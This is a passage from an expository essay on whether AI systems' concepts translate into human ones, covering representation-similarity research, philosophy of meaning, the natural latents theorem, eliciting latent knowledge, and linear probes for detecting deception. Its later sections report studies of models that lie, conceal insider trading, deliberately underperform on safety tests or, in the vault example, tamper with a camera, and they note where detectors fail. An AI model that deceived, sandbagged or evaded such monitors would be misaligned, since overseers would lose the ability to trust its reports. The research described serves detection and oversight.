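The method worked less well on unfamiliar material. The training passages came from search engine questions and Wikipedia answers. On medical records, the accuracy for one pair of models fell from 84 per cent to 1 per cent, but the average similarity between the translated lists and the correct ones only fell from 0.83 to 0.82. The translated lists were still close to the correct ones, but no longer close enough to identify the right record, so someone checking only the average would have missed the problem. Some other pairs of models still scored 100 per cent on the medical records.

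All of this work translates between models. Jha and colleagues restrict their claim to networks with the same training objective and the same kind of data, and people share neither with a text-embedding model. Nobody has a million human brain responses to passages of text with which to train the human side of such a translator. Training was also unstable even between models, so Jha and colleagues started it several times and kept the best attempt.

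### Whether models converge as they improve

The similarity view would be more attractive if capable systems tended towards a single structure, because a checker could then expect a match and look for exceptions. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks converge on a shared model of reality as they become more capable, even if one learns from pictures and another from text. As part of their evidence, they compared nearest neighbours in language and vision models, using 1,024 pictures with captions from Wikipedia. The more capable the language model, the more its neighbours among the captions agreed with a vision model's neighbours among the pictures. If the world itself produces this common structure, we might expect people to share it.

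The evidence has drawn heavy criticism in 2026. In February, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identified two reasons why larger models could look more alike without being so. First, the CKA score of two unrelated networks rises as their activation vectors get longer relative to the number of inputs. Second, researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best score, so deeper models have more chances to score high by luck.

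Their correction is to shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to the pictures, and repeat the whole analysis many times, including the search for the best layers. This gives a threshold τ that only about 5 per cent of the shuffled scores exceed. A real score *s*, on a scale with a maximum of 1, becomes

*s*_cal = max(0, (*s* − τ) / (1 − τ))

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between a language model's capability and its CKA score from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation between capability and nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which items are neighbours, but they found little evidence that the models' overall geometry converges.

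Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, then questioned how much the agreement on neighbours means. In a set of 1,024 pictures, a picture's nearest neighbour may not be very similar to it, and two models can share a neighbour just because the set contains nothing closer. When the researchers enlarged the set to 15 million, the overlap between a vision model and a language model at *k* = 10 fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In their illustration, the vision model's nearest neighbour for a picture of a car is another car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make of car in any pose. Agreement remained stable between models that both used pictures or both used text.

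Overlap between vision and language models also remained stable when the neighbourhood grew with the set to always include the nearest 1 per cent. The models therefore share broad categories but arrange the members of a category differently. Takahashi and colleagues found much the same between people and vision models.

In September, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argued in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that Gröger and colleagues had confused two differences between nearest-neighbour overlap and CKA. Nearest-neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA is global and uses them. To separate the two differences, they used a global measure that ignores exact distances. They found each model's minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items, and counted the links that two models' trees had in common. This overlap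 was above chance for all 204 pairs of models and generally rose with capability.

They then required the shared links to have similar lengths as well. Each link counted for

*w* = exp(−|log *D* − log *D′*| / τ)

where *D* and *D′* are its lengths in the two models, on a common scale, and a smaller τ (unrelated to the threshold above) is stricter. At τ = 0.1, a link whose lengths differ by 10 per cent counts for about 0.39. At that setting, the models kept 39.2 per cent of their local agreement and 34.9 per cent of their global agreement, and at τ = 0.01 they kept less than 6 per cent of either. A stricter standard is bound to lower the scores. It is more telling that the tendency for capable models to agree more closely also weakened. You and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are related much more than on how far apart they are.

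Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, replied to all of these papers in October. They point out that a minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. In their experiments, about 88 per cent of the links that two trees shared were of this kind, so tree overlap mostly repeats a local measure. They also found that the correction for layer searches can itself remove a trend. It turned a correlation of 0.68 between size and CKA score into −0.85 among the LLaMA-1 language models, but hardly changed the correlation among the Pythia models. When they compared fixed layers and kept the original preparation of the data, the trend had the same direction after the correction in all four families of models. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

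Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the fall that Koepke and colleagues observed to a change of scale. With more pictures in the set, each picture's ten nearest neighbours are closer to it, so the test becomes finer. That seems right, but it doesn't help a checker much, because the human concept of choice and its faulty counterpart differ at a fine scale, where vision and language models agree least. Shi and colleagues also found that, in one family of language models, normalising the activations differently changed the correlation between model size and CKA score from 0.70 to −1.00, which should worry anyone who wants to certify a system by its score.

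Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, suggest why models might place the same objects near each other but at different distances. They suppose that each object has a small number of attributes, which every good model represents as directions in its activations. Two objects with many attributes in common will be neighbours in any such model. The distance between them depends on how much weight the model gives each attribute, which varies with its design and training. To test this idea, they used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Models were often more alike in these features than in their original activations.

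The same account predicts that models will agree less about things they have seldom encountered, because they have had less data to learn the attributes from. Bangachev and colleagues tested this on common English words and found that language models and text-embedding models agreed more closely on the more frequent ones. Disagreement shrank with frequency roughly as their theory predicts, with errors proportional to 1/√*f* for a word of frequency *f*. If the pattern extends from words to situations, we should expect two systems to differ on cases such as a yes obtained by an unusual kind of manipulation.

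These studies of convergence compare models only with one another. Even if all models eventually shared one structure, a checker would still have to compare it with the human one. The direct comparisons described here cover only colours and pictures of everyday objects, not concepts such as consent and deception, which depend on what a person understood.

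## The view that meaning is underdetermined, and a theorem on when concepts must translate

Even if two systems' similarity structures matched perfectly, some philosophers would deny that the systems must mean the same things by their concepts. Their arguments were originally about people, and began with the case of a linguist who must translate an unknown language without a dictionary or interpreter.

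### Rabbits, cherries and rival translations

In *Word and Object* (1960), the American philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist translating an unknown language. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But wherever there is a rabbit, there are also undetached rabbit parts and a brief stage in a rabbit's life, and "gavagai" might mean either. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but would first have to translate "is the same as". Someone who translates "gavagai" as "rabbit part" can translate that phrase as "belongs to the same rabbit as", and the speaker's answers will still fit. Quine concluded that rival translations could fit everything the speakers would ever say, and that no further fact makes one of them correct.

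A single case of someone being manipulated into saying yes would separate the two concepts of choice, but no test separates Quine's translations. A designer could accept that, because if a system protects rabbits just as people would in every possible situation, it hardly matters whether it thinks of them as rabbits or as collections of parts. But a checker sees only a sample of situations, so a rival reading that fits the sample may still fail in other situations.

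Hilary Putnam gave a more general argument in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). It uses a permutation π, which can be any rule that swaps the objects in the world around. If each name that referred to *a* now refers to π(*a*), and each predicate now applies to π(*x*) exactly when it used to apply to *x*, every sentence keeps its truth value. For example, in a world that contains only a dog called Rex and a teapot, π could swap the two. "Rex" would then refer to the teapot, "barks" would be true only of the teapot, and "Rex barks" would still be true. Putnam showed how to reinterpret "A cat is on a mat" so that "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to trees, while the sentence remains true in exactly the same circumstances.

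The argument counts against the idea that relations alone give a concept its content, since a permutation leaves all the relations between words intact. One reply is that "dog" refers to dogs because dogs cause people to use the word. Putnam answered that the word "cause" can be reinterpreted too. Many philosophers find this unconvincing, because the causal connection itself, not anybody's description of it, is supposed to fix the reference. A checker can at least show a network pictures of dogs and teapots and see which produce a given activation.

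### Nearly identical predictions, different insides

A mathematical result about neural networks bears on the same question. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, studied models that choose a label or a next word *y* for an input *x* with probability

p(*y* | *x*) = exp(*f*(*x*)·*g*(*y*)) / Σ exp(*f*(*x*)·*g*(*y′*)), summed over all labels *y′*

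Here *f*(*x*) is the activation for the input and *g*(*y*) is a vector the model learned for the label. The product *f*(*x*)·*g*(*y*) is large when the two point the same way. Many classifiers and language models have this form.

If two such models give exactly the same probabilities for every input and label, and their vectors span the whole space, then a single linear map converts one model's activations into the other's. But Nielsen and colleagues proved that two such models can still differ greatly inside when their probabilities agree almost perfectly. They measured agreement by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average evidence, in bits, that one case provides for telling two sets of predictions apart.

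Their proof also uses a permutation. Suppose that each model has four label vectors, spaced at right angles around a circle. In one model the order is cat, dog, truck, ship, so "cat" is next to "dog" and opposite "truck". The other model swaps "dog" and "truck". In both, each picture's activation has length 1 and points exactly along the vector for the correct label. If the label vectors have length 10, both models give the correct label a probability of about 0.9999 on every picture, and the KL divergence between them is about 0.0007 bits. At length 20 it is less than a ten-millionth of a bit. Lengthening the label vectors does not move the activations, and no linear map turns one model's activations into the other's.

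Nielsen and colleagues found substantial differences of this kind between real networks that classified small photographs about equally well. In experiments with artificial data, wider networks tended to be more alike. So the problem occurs in practice, though it may lessen as models grow.

The two models in the example differ in the tiny probabilities they give to wrong labels, and a stricter measure can detect this. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) looks for measures under which close predictions guarantee similar representations. The comparison requires two models with the same number of labels and the same number of dimensions, so it can't be used to compare a person with a network.

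### Charity, function and error

Donald Davidson, who took up Quine's problem in the 1970s, thought that interpreters have more evidence to use than single words. They have to make sense of a speaker's beliefs, desires and actions together, and can do so only by assuming that most of the beliefs are true and consistent, which Davidson called the principle of charity. A translation is bad if it implies that the speakers believe teapots bark, even if it fits what they say when a dog is present. Davidson also argued that we would have no reason to call something a language if nobody could translate even part of it. Loosemore had this kind of theory of meaning in mind when he dismissed "alien semantics" as incoherent.

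Davidson thought that charity leaves more than one acceptable translation. He compared the differences between them to those between Celsius and Fahrenheit, which record the same temperatures with different numbers. If he was right, a checker can ignore Putnam's permuted reading about cherries, because it records the same facts as the ordinary reading.

But charity is a poor rule for certifying a machine, because it applies to the whole pattern of belief and allows for scattered errors. The concept of choice that ignores manipulation would count as one such error among thousands of sensible verdicts. A charitable interpreter would say that the system means "choice" and sometimes misapplies it, but the checker needs to know whether the system will keep misapplying it.

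Landau and Keren (2026) present the current version of this worry in *The Concept of Representation in ML*. They dispute the claim that models converge on the structure of reality, arguing that a similarity score can show that two systems organise their inputs alike, but not what either system represents.

They rely on a puzzle that Jerry Fodor called the disjunction problem. Suppose an internal state occurs whenever a system sees a dog, and also when it sees a horse in poor light. The state might represent "dog", in which case the system is sometimes wrong, or "dog, or horse in poor light", in which case it is always right. The record of what causes the state fits both descriptions. The faulty concept of choice raises the same puzzle, since applying it to a yes obtained by manipulation is an error if the concept means "she chose this" but not if it means "she said yes".

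On some theories, a state's function determines what it represents. A state represents dogs if it evolved to help an animal deal with dogs, so its response to a badly lit horse is a malfunction. Davidson objected with a thought experiment in which lightning strikes a swamp and happens to create an exact copy of a man. The copy has no evolutionary history, so on these theories its thoughts are about nothing. Language models have no evolutionary history either. Landau and Keren favour Nicholas Shea's version, in which learning and design can also give a state its function, provided the system uses the state to succeed at something.

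On this view, a checker can investigate what a state means by finding out which parts of the network use it and what they use it for. This requires examining the network's internals more closely than comparing distances does, and it may not produce an answer. If training never included a yes obtained by manipulation, "she chose this" and "she said yes" both describe what the state was useful for, and the system's history gives no reason to prefer either description.

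### When a translation must exist

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, start from Quine's problem but note that translation mostly works. Babies learn a word from a few examples, so they must have narrowed down its possible meanings before they heard it. Wentworth and Lorell ask when translation is guaranteed.

They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who observe the same things, *X*₁ and *X*₂, and make the same predictions about them. Each explains the observations with a latent variable, a quantity in the agent's model that the agent doesn't observe directly. Alice's is Λᴬ and Bob's is Λᴮ. Alice wants to be sure that Λᴬ is a function of Λᴮ, whatever Λᴮ turns out to be, so that anyone who knew Λᴮ's value could in principle work out Λᴬ's.

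The answer depends on two properties. A latent has the property of *mediation* if it accounts for everything that the observations have in common:

P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = P(*X*₁ | Λ) × P(*X*₂ | Λ)

Once Λ is known, *X*₁ provides no further information about *X*₂. A latent has the property of *redundancy* if each observation is enough to work it out alone:

Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂)

A latent with both properties is called a natural latent. The temperature of a gas is the standard example. Any sizeable portion of the gas is enough to estimate the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the motions of molecules in one portion provide almost no information about those in a distant one.

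The theorem assumes that both agents' latents satisfy the mediation condition. Alice's guarantee then holds if and only if her latent also satisfies the redundancy condition, which makes it a natural latent.

A short proof shows that redundancy is enough. Once the value of Bob's latent is fixed, *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent, so *f*₁(*X*₁) and *f*₂(*X*₂) are too. But both are readings of Alice's latent, and they always agree. If Alice's latent could still take either of two values with equal probability, for example, two independent readings would disagree half the time. Alice's latent can therefore have only one value for each value of Bob's, which makes it a function of Bob's latent.

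For the other direction, Bob can use the raw observation *X*₁ as his latent, since *X*₁ trivially accounts for anything it shares with *X*₂. If Alice's latent is a function of every latent Bob might use, it must be a function of *X*₁. By the same reasoning, it must also be a function of *X*₂, so it satisfies the redundancy condition.

The theorem is attractive for a checker because it requires little of the AI system. Let Alice be a person and Bob an AI system. The checker tests whether Alice's concept, which people can discuss and measure, is a natural latent. The checker needs to know only two things about Bob: that his predictions agree with Alice's, and that his latents account for the dependence between the observations. The checker doesn't need to interpret any of Bob's latents.

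### An example with 2,000 coin flips

Real concepts satisfy these conditions only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell allow for error. They measure it in bits of entropy, where H(Λ | *X*) is the uncertainty about Λ that remains once *X* is known. It is 0 for something certain and 1 for a fair coin. If the mediation condition holds to within ε_med and each redundancy condition to within ε_red, then for two observations

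H(redundant latent | mediating latent) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

Their numerical example is about Carol, who has a coin with an unknown bias and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which is the side that came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips.

The bias satisfies mediation exactly, because the two batches are independent once it is known. The median satisfies redundancy approximately, because the two batches nearly always have the same median. Their medians are likely to differ only if the bias is close to one half. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03 either way, so the median is in doubt for about 6% of the possible biases, and for those it is uncertain by roughly one bit. A rough estimate of the error is therefore 0.06 bits, and the full calculation gives 0.058. By the theorem, anyone who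 knows the bias has at most 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median.

The translation works in only one direction. The bias almost determines the median, but the median leaves the bias largely undetermined, because it can't distinguish a coin that lands heads 55 per cent of the time from one that lands heads 95 per cent of the time. The median is therefore not a natural latent. By a standard approximation, the two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and the median accounts for only about 0.9 of them.

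Wentworth and Lorell expect the bias itself to be approximately natural, as they say of the similar case of a biased die. It is only approximately natural because one batch doesn't determine the exact bias, so Alice would have to round it. If she rounds finely, a single batch often fails to give her the rounded value, but if she rounds coarsely, the batches still share information that the rounded value leaves out.

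This affects how widely the theorem applies. In the online discussion of *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell explain that an earlier version of their work used a looser kind of natural latent, which the observations need not completely determine. They thought they had proved that the stricter kind exists wherever the looser kind does, but the proof had a fatal flaw, so the question is still open.

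### Three assumptions

The theorem requires agreement on predictions, and even small disagreements can matter a great deal. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* gives a counterexample about a communication line that carries a million bits. One agent expects the output to be an exact copy of the input, while another expects it to be unrelated to the input. Each allows a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰, or one in a quadrillion, that the other is right. The KL divergence between their predictions is about 50 bits in either direction, which is tiny compared with the million bits the line carries.

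For the trusting agent, the input and output share the whole message, so its natural latent is that message. The sceptical agent's natural latent is empty, because for that agent the input and output share nothing. Both latents satisfy the conditions to within about a billionth of a bit, but their information content differs by a million bits.

A reader objected that these agents really do believe in different worlds, and that a person and a system trained on similar data probably wouldn't differ in this way. That seems fair. The post suggests that KL divergence may be the wrong measure of agreement, and constructs other natural latents for which the two agents agree, to within about 100 bits, on what each value implies about the message. It also proves a general bound for latents of this sort, but the bound gets worse as the number of variables grows. Still, a single observation could undo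 a match that a checker had already confirmed. If the sceptical agent sees one message arrive intact, its natural latent changes from nothing to a million bits.

The condition also fails for a system that predicts much better than people do, and people often build systems for that reason. But the theorem allows the agents to disagree about other observations, so a checker could apply the theorem only where people and the system predict equally well.

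The agents must also agree on how to divide what they observe into *X*₁ and *X*₂, and the theorem does not provide this division. Agreeing is easy for two portions of gas or two batches of flips, but harder when a person sees and hears a conversation while a system receives fragments of text.

The last assumption is that a natural latent exists. In the exact case, *f*₁(*X*₁) must always equal *f*₂(*X*₂). If every value of *X*₁ can occur with every value of *X*₂, however rarely, only a constant satisfies this. Exact natural latents are therefore uncommon outside artificial examples, and most interesting cases are approximate.

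When all the assumptions hold, the theorem shows that a translation exists but does not provide it. If Bob's latent is the raw data, a complete record of the molecules, and Alice's is the temperature, then "Alice's latent is a function of Bob's" means only that someone could compute the temperature from that record. The theorem does not limit the function's length or complexity. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the agents still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents. Asked about uses in AI safety, one of them wrote that anyone applying the work directly to language models is "probably very deeply confused".

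### Whether consent would qualify

*Why Care About Natural Latents?* explains that the theory matters because people's values depend on latent variables in their own models of the world, not on the positions of atoms. Consent, for example, can't be observed directly, so someone who cares about it needs it to translate accurately into the AI system's terms.

For the customer who accepts a quote for a new roof, let *X*₁ be a transcript of her conversation with the roofer and *X*₂ a record of what she does over the following year. The faulty concept, "she said yes", is a better natural latent than the human concept, "she consented". "She said yes" comes close to redundancy, because the yes is in the transcript and she later pays the bill and lets the workmen in. "She consented" is much further from it, because if the roofer lied about the state of the old roof, the transcript doesn't show that,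 and the later record shows it only if she finds out.

Dividing the evidence differently doesn't help much. Let *X*₁ be what the roofer knew and *X*₂ what he told her. To tell whether he deceived her, we have to compare the two, but redundancy requires that either one be enough alone. One reader of *Natural Latents* raised the general problem that people often care about things that ordinary sensors don't come close to determining.

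The allowance for error makes this problem worse because the error is an average over cases, so a concept can be wrong about every rare case and still pass. Suppose one yes in 1,000 results from a lie that leaves no trace. Knowing that someone said yes then leaves only about 0.011 bits of uncertainty about whether she consented, much less than the 0.12 bits in the coin example. Consent now counts as approximately redundant, but a "translation" that ignores manipulation is well within the permitted error.

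Consent might do better as a general rule than as a fact about one sale. If we divided all the court cases about consent into two large random halves, each half would probably support much the same account of what consent requires. The rule would resemble the bias of a coin, with each case as one flip. Showing this would require explaining what makes consent to surgery and consent to a roof repair two instances of the same thing. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* raises a similar question, what makes the redness of a marker "the same as" the redness of a car, and proves a theorem prompted by it, but doesn't explain how the two are connected.

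The rule has also changed over time. Hu (2025), in *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence*, emphasises that human concepts shift, split and merge, as "planet" did when astronomers excluded Pluto. Doctors once treated a patient's agreement as sufficient, but later required that she also understand the risks. Old and new cases would therefore support different accounts of consent. Hu also observes that conveying a concept to someone with similar experience takes little effort, while explaining "horse" to people who have never seen one takes a lot. Consent would be similarly hard to explain to a system with little experience of deception.

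### Wentworth and Yudkowsky on alien concepts

Whether any of this matters depends on how much the concepts of advanced AI systems will differ from human ones. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (Wentworth, 2024) traces most of Wentworth's differences with Eliezer Yudkowsky to this question. Wentworth expects natural abstraction to hold, meaning that most human concepts have a faithful and not extremely long translation into a capable system's ontology. He thinks Yudkowsky rejects this, and quotes an earlier list in which Yudkowsky called such a system "utterly alien on a staggering scale".

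Wentworth puts the probability that Yudkowsky is basically right at about 10 to 20 per cent, and says that if natural abstraction fails, it would be reasonable to estimate a 99 per cent chance of catastrophe. In that case people couldn't give a system reliable instructions, because none of its concepts would faithfully match their words. A system with a goal of keeping "humans" around would apply its own version of the concept, and might replace people with something that satisfied it but needed fewer resources.

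Yudkowsky's reply is more moderate than the quotation. He expects some agreement on purely predictive concepts about the natural world, and wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons. He expects less agreement on concepts that concern possible actions, and least on what he calls reflective concepts, whose borders depend partly on the thinker's own internals. His example is "easy to understand", which doesn't describe a feature of the environment. A system that experiences nothing like effort may not have this concept, though he allows that it might. He considers both human values and corrigibility (a system's willingness to let people correct it) heavily reflective.

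On this account, consent is a hard case. People usually think that a patient gave proper consent only if the doctor's explanation was clear enough for her to understand, so the concept of consent includes the concept "easy to understand". One commenter objected that a system which predicts people well has to model what they value, because their behaviour depends on it. Such a system would model what a patient finds easy to understand as it would any other fact about the environment. The system would then contain some version of the concept, but the commenter added that this gives no reason to expect the system's own goals to use it.

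Wentworth's extreme example is a system that models the whole world as quantum fields. Its model contains simulated people, but the system never reasons in terms of people. A commenter objected that such a system could still answer questions in human terms, much as a physicist can solve a mechanics problem without using quantum theory. Wentworth, who said he was playing devil's advocate, replied that the system could work out which sounds would bring about the results it wanted. If asked to improve a company in a way that its owners would accept, it would pursue its own version of "accept". Another participant said the danger arises when nobody is present. While a person is there to approve or object, the system can predict her reaction from the physics, but once she is gone it must rely on whatever stand-in for her approval it learned in training.

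The theorem doesn't settle this dispute. A complete description of the quantum fields would determine the temperature of a room, so even this alien system satisfies the guarantee for temperature. Wentworth and Yudkowsky disagree about whether the translation would be short enough for anyone to use, and for which concepts. Yudkowsky also suspects that they disagree more about whether machine learning can reliably direct a system towards any intended goal, even when a reasonably short translation exists. Wentworth doubts that they disagree about this, because he doesn't expect ordinary training to manage it either. He hopes that researchers will find the right concept inside a system and redirect the system's search for plans towards that concept.

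## The view that only the concepts that matter need to be located

Wentworth's plan requires finding one concept inside a system, and many researchers think a checker should aim for no more than that. A designer worried about lies has to find where a network represents truth, and one worried about consent has to find whatever distinguishes freely given consent from consent obtained by manipulation. Neither has to know what the rest of the network represents. The critic of Loosemore's checking module complained that someone would have to pick out the right concept from others that look very similar. On this view, picking out that concept is the whole task, and the checker can do it with labelled examples.

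Locating one concept also takes little computation. If a network's activations have 4,096 numbers each, a probe for the concept has only 4,097 parameters to fit. It is much harder to show that the probe detects the intended concept rather than something that accompanied it in the training examples.

### How a probe works

To train a probe, a checker collects cases, labels them, runs them through the network and records the activations at one layer. A common type of probe then estimates the probability that the concept applies:

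p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w*·*x* + *b*)))

Here *x* is the activation and *w* is a list of weights, one for each number in *x*. The product *w*·*x* is what you get by multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results. Training adjusts *w* and the constant *b* until p is close to 1 for cases where the concept applies and close to 0 for the others. A simpler probe needs only the average activation of each group, μ₁ where the concept applies and μ₀ where it doesn't:

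*w* = μ₁ − μ₀

Suppose activations have just two numbers. The first is high when someone says yes, and the second is high when the other party deceives her. The checker doesn't know this, and nobody in the training cases deceives anyone. Cases labeled "choice" average (3, 1) and cases labeled "force" average (−1, 1), so *w* = (4, 0). The checker sets the threshold at 4, the score of the point halfway between the averages. A free yes at (3, 1) scores 12 and a refusal at (−1, 1) scores −4. But a yes obtained by a lie, at (3, 5), also scores 12, so the probe classifies it as a choice.

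The network represents the lie, but the probe gives no weight to the number that encodes it. If the checker adds as many deceived yeses as there were refusals and labels them "force", the average for force becomes (1, 3), *w* becomes (2, −2) and the threshold becomes 0. A free yes now scores 4, while a refusal and a deceived yes both score −4. Changing only the examples has made the probe right about all three.

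### The diamond in the vault

This remedy requires someone who can recognise the yes answers that came from deception. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked what to do when nobody can. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which was involved in the report, described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI system's model of the world and a human's.

In their example, an AI system operates the machinery of a vault to protect a diamond. One part, the predictor, takes a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. The system searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of these actions may replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. People could install more cameras, but a clever enough plan might defeat those too.

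If the predictor correctly forecasts the video from a camera that someone has tampered with, its internal computation must reflect the tampering somehow. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a "reporter", a second output that uses the same internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People would train the reporter on cases simple enough that they are sure of the answer, and hope it also answers correctly in harder cases.

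Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training. One, the direct translator, states what the predictor represents as true. For example, the predictor might represent what is at every point in space, while people think in terms of places such as "in the vault" and "in the thief's bag". The direct translator would find the point where the diamond is and report which of these places contains it. The other, the human simulator, uses only the actions and the predicted video, and reports what a person would conclude from them.

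| Case | Where the diamond is | Direct translator | Human simulator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody breaks in | In the vault | "In the vault" | "In the vault" |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Gone | "Gone" | "Gone" |
| A thief leaves a perfect fake | Gone | "Gone" | "In the vault" |

People can reliably label only the first two kinds of case, and the reporters agree on those. If a perfect fake got into the training data, people would label it "in the vault", and training would favour the human simulator because it copies their mistake.

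Christiano and colleagues treat the problem as a game between a "builder", who proposes a training method, and a "breaker", who looks for a case where it could fail. In one proposal, a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and then labels what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses and the operator exploits number 9. An observer who thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 will miss it, so a reporter that imitates this observer gives wrong answers in training.

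The breaker responds with a reporter that imitates a more thorough observer who checks all 100 weaknesses. This reporter agrees with every label the operator can supply, but it fails when the system finds a method of tampering that no person would think of. Christiano and colleagues conclude that better data alone can't solve the problem, and that something about the training must favour the direct translator.

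Their standard is deliberately strict. One plausible failure is enough to reject a method, so the argument doesn't show how often real training would produce a human simulator. They limit themselves to clear questions about the world, such as whether a thief has swapped the diamond for a fake, and set aside unclear ones, such as whether it is still the same diamond after a thief replaces its atoms one at a time over many years. Consent has many unclear cases, so locating it is a harder problem than theirs. They admit that they can't say exactly what the translation should be or why one should exist, though Wentworth and Lorell's theorem partly answers the second question.

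### Models that give Bob the wrong answers

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, looked for the problem in real networks. They took eight open language models, with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters, and trained a separate copy of each on each of 12 sets of questions, producing 96 models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a systematic mistake when the name was "Bob". For example, when Bob's name appeared with an addition problem, the model marked the sum as correct only if its first digit was one too high. When his name appeared with a film or product review, the model labeled the review positive if it contained any word from a list of 2,000 positive words.

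The researchers trained probes on prompts with Alice's name and then applied them to prompts with Bob's. The correct answer and the model's answer are the same for Alice, so a probe might pick up either, but they differ for Bob. The researchers also trained probes only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. This test is closest to the situation in the vault, where people can label only easy cases in which the system's answers are trustworthy.

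They scored each probe by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. They then calculated how much of a gap the probe had closed:

gap recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor came from a probe trained to predict Bob's wrong answers, and the ceiling from one trained with correct answers on Alice's prompts. The best method used contrast pairs, in which the network receives the same question twice, once with each possible answer, and the probe uses both activations. It recovered 89 per cent of the gap between floor and ceiling when the test questions were no harder than the training ones. When it was trained on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones, it recovered 75 per cent, with an AUROC of 0.79 against a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87.

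These models thus encoded the correct answer in a usable form even when they gave the wrong one. The encoding was clearest in the middle layers. In later layers, some probes tracked the model's upcoming output instead, so a checker who chose the wrong layer would have recovered Bob's errors rather than the correct answers. Results also varied by subject, with the best method recovering 92 per cent of the gap for questions about which hemisphere a city is in, but only 40 per cent for science questions.

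Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, repeated the experiment on Mamba, a differently designed network that carries a compressed state from word to word. Probes trained on Alice's easy questions scored above 0.7 on Bob's hard ones, so the result does not depend on one type of network.

Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect untrustworthy answers without deciding which answer was right. They recorded how the probe scores from every layer normally vary on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far each new case fell outside that range. The best detector distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones with an average AUROC of 0.95, although it was built without any examples of Bob. Such a detector could be useful as an alarm, but every abnormal prompt in this test contained Bob's name instead of Alice's, and a system that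 deceives people in practice may not provide such a clear signal.

The experiment separated the truth from what the model says, but could not separate it from what an informed person would say. People know the answers to all of these questions, so a probe that worked like the human simulator would have done as well as one that worked like the direct translator.

### Tests on deception since 2025

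Mallen and colleagues had trained their models to err whenever they saw a particular word. Later tests used larger models and lies that were less artificial. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on simple examples, such as responses to instructions to be honest or deceptive, and tested them on a 70-billion-parameter model as it concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety tests. The AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1 per cent of ordinary chat responses, their probe caught 95 to 99 per cent of the deceptive ones.

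How useful the probe is depends on how rare deception is. Suppose one response in 10,000 is deceptive. Out of a million responses, the probe would catch at least 95 of the 100 deceptive ones but also flag about 10,000 honest ones, so only about one alarm in 100 would be real. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues considered the probe's performance insufficient for a robust defence.

Other tests have been less favourable. *Liars' Bench* (2025) assembled 72,863 lies and honest responses from four models and found that existing detectors consistently missed some kinds of lie, especially those that nobody could recognise from the transcript alone. A checker most needs access to activations to catch these lies. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports that detectors fail on role-play and rely on spurious correlations. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) favours separate detectors for particular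 kinds of deception, which would make the task larger than locating a single concept.

The direction that represents a concept may also change. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) found that a model can represent a statement as factual at the beginning of a conversation and as non-factual by the end. A checker who uses short test prompts to locate the direction for truth may therefore have to locate it again under the conditions in which people use the system.

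### Whether the probe has found truth or belief

Some researchers hoped to avoid labels altogether, since human labels are what favours the human simulator. Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a method called contrast-consistent search in 2022. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. If p⁺ is the probe's score for a statement and p⁻ its score for the negation, training minimises

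(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

averaged over many pairs. The first term requires the two scores to add up to 1, and the second prevents the probe from giving every statement a score of one half.

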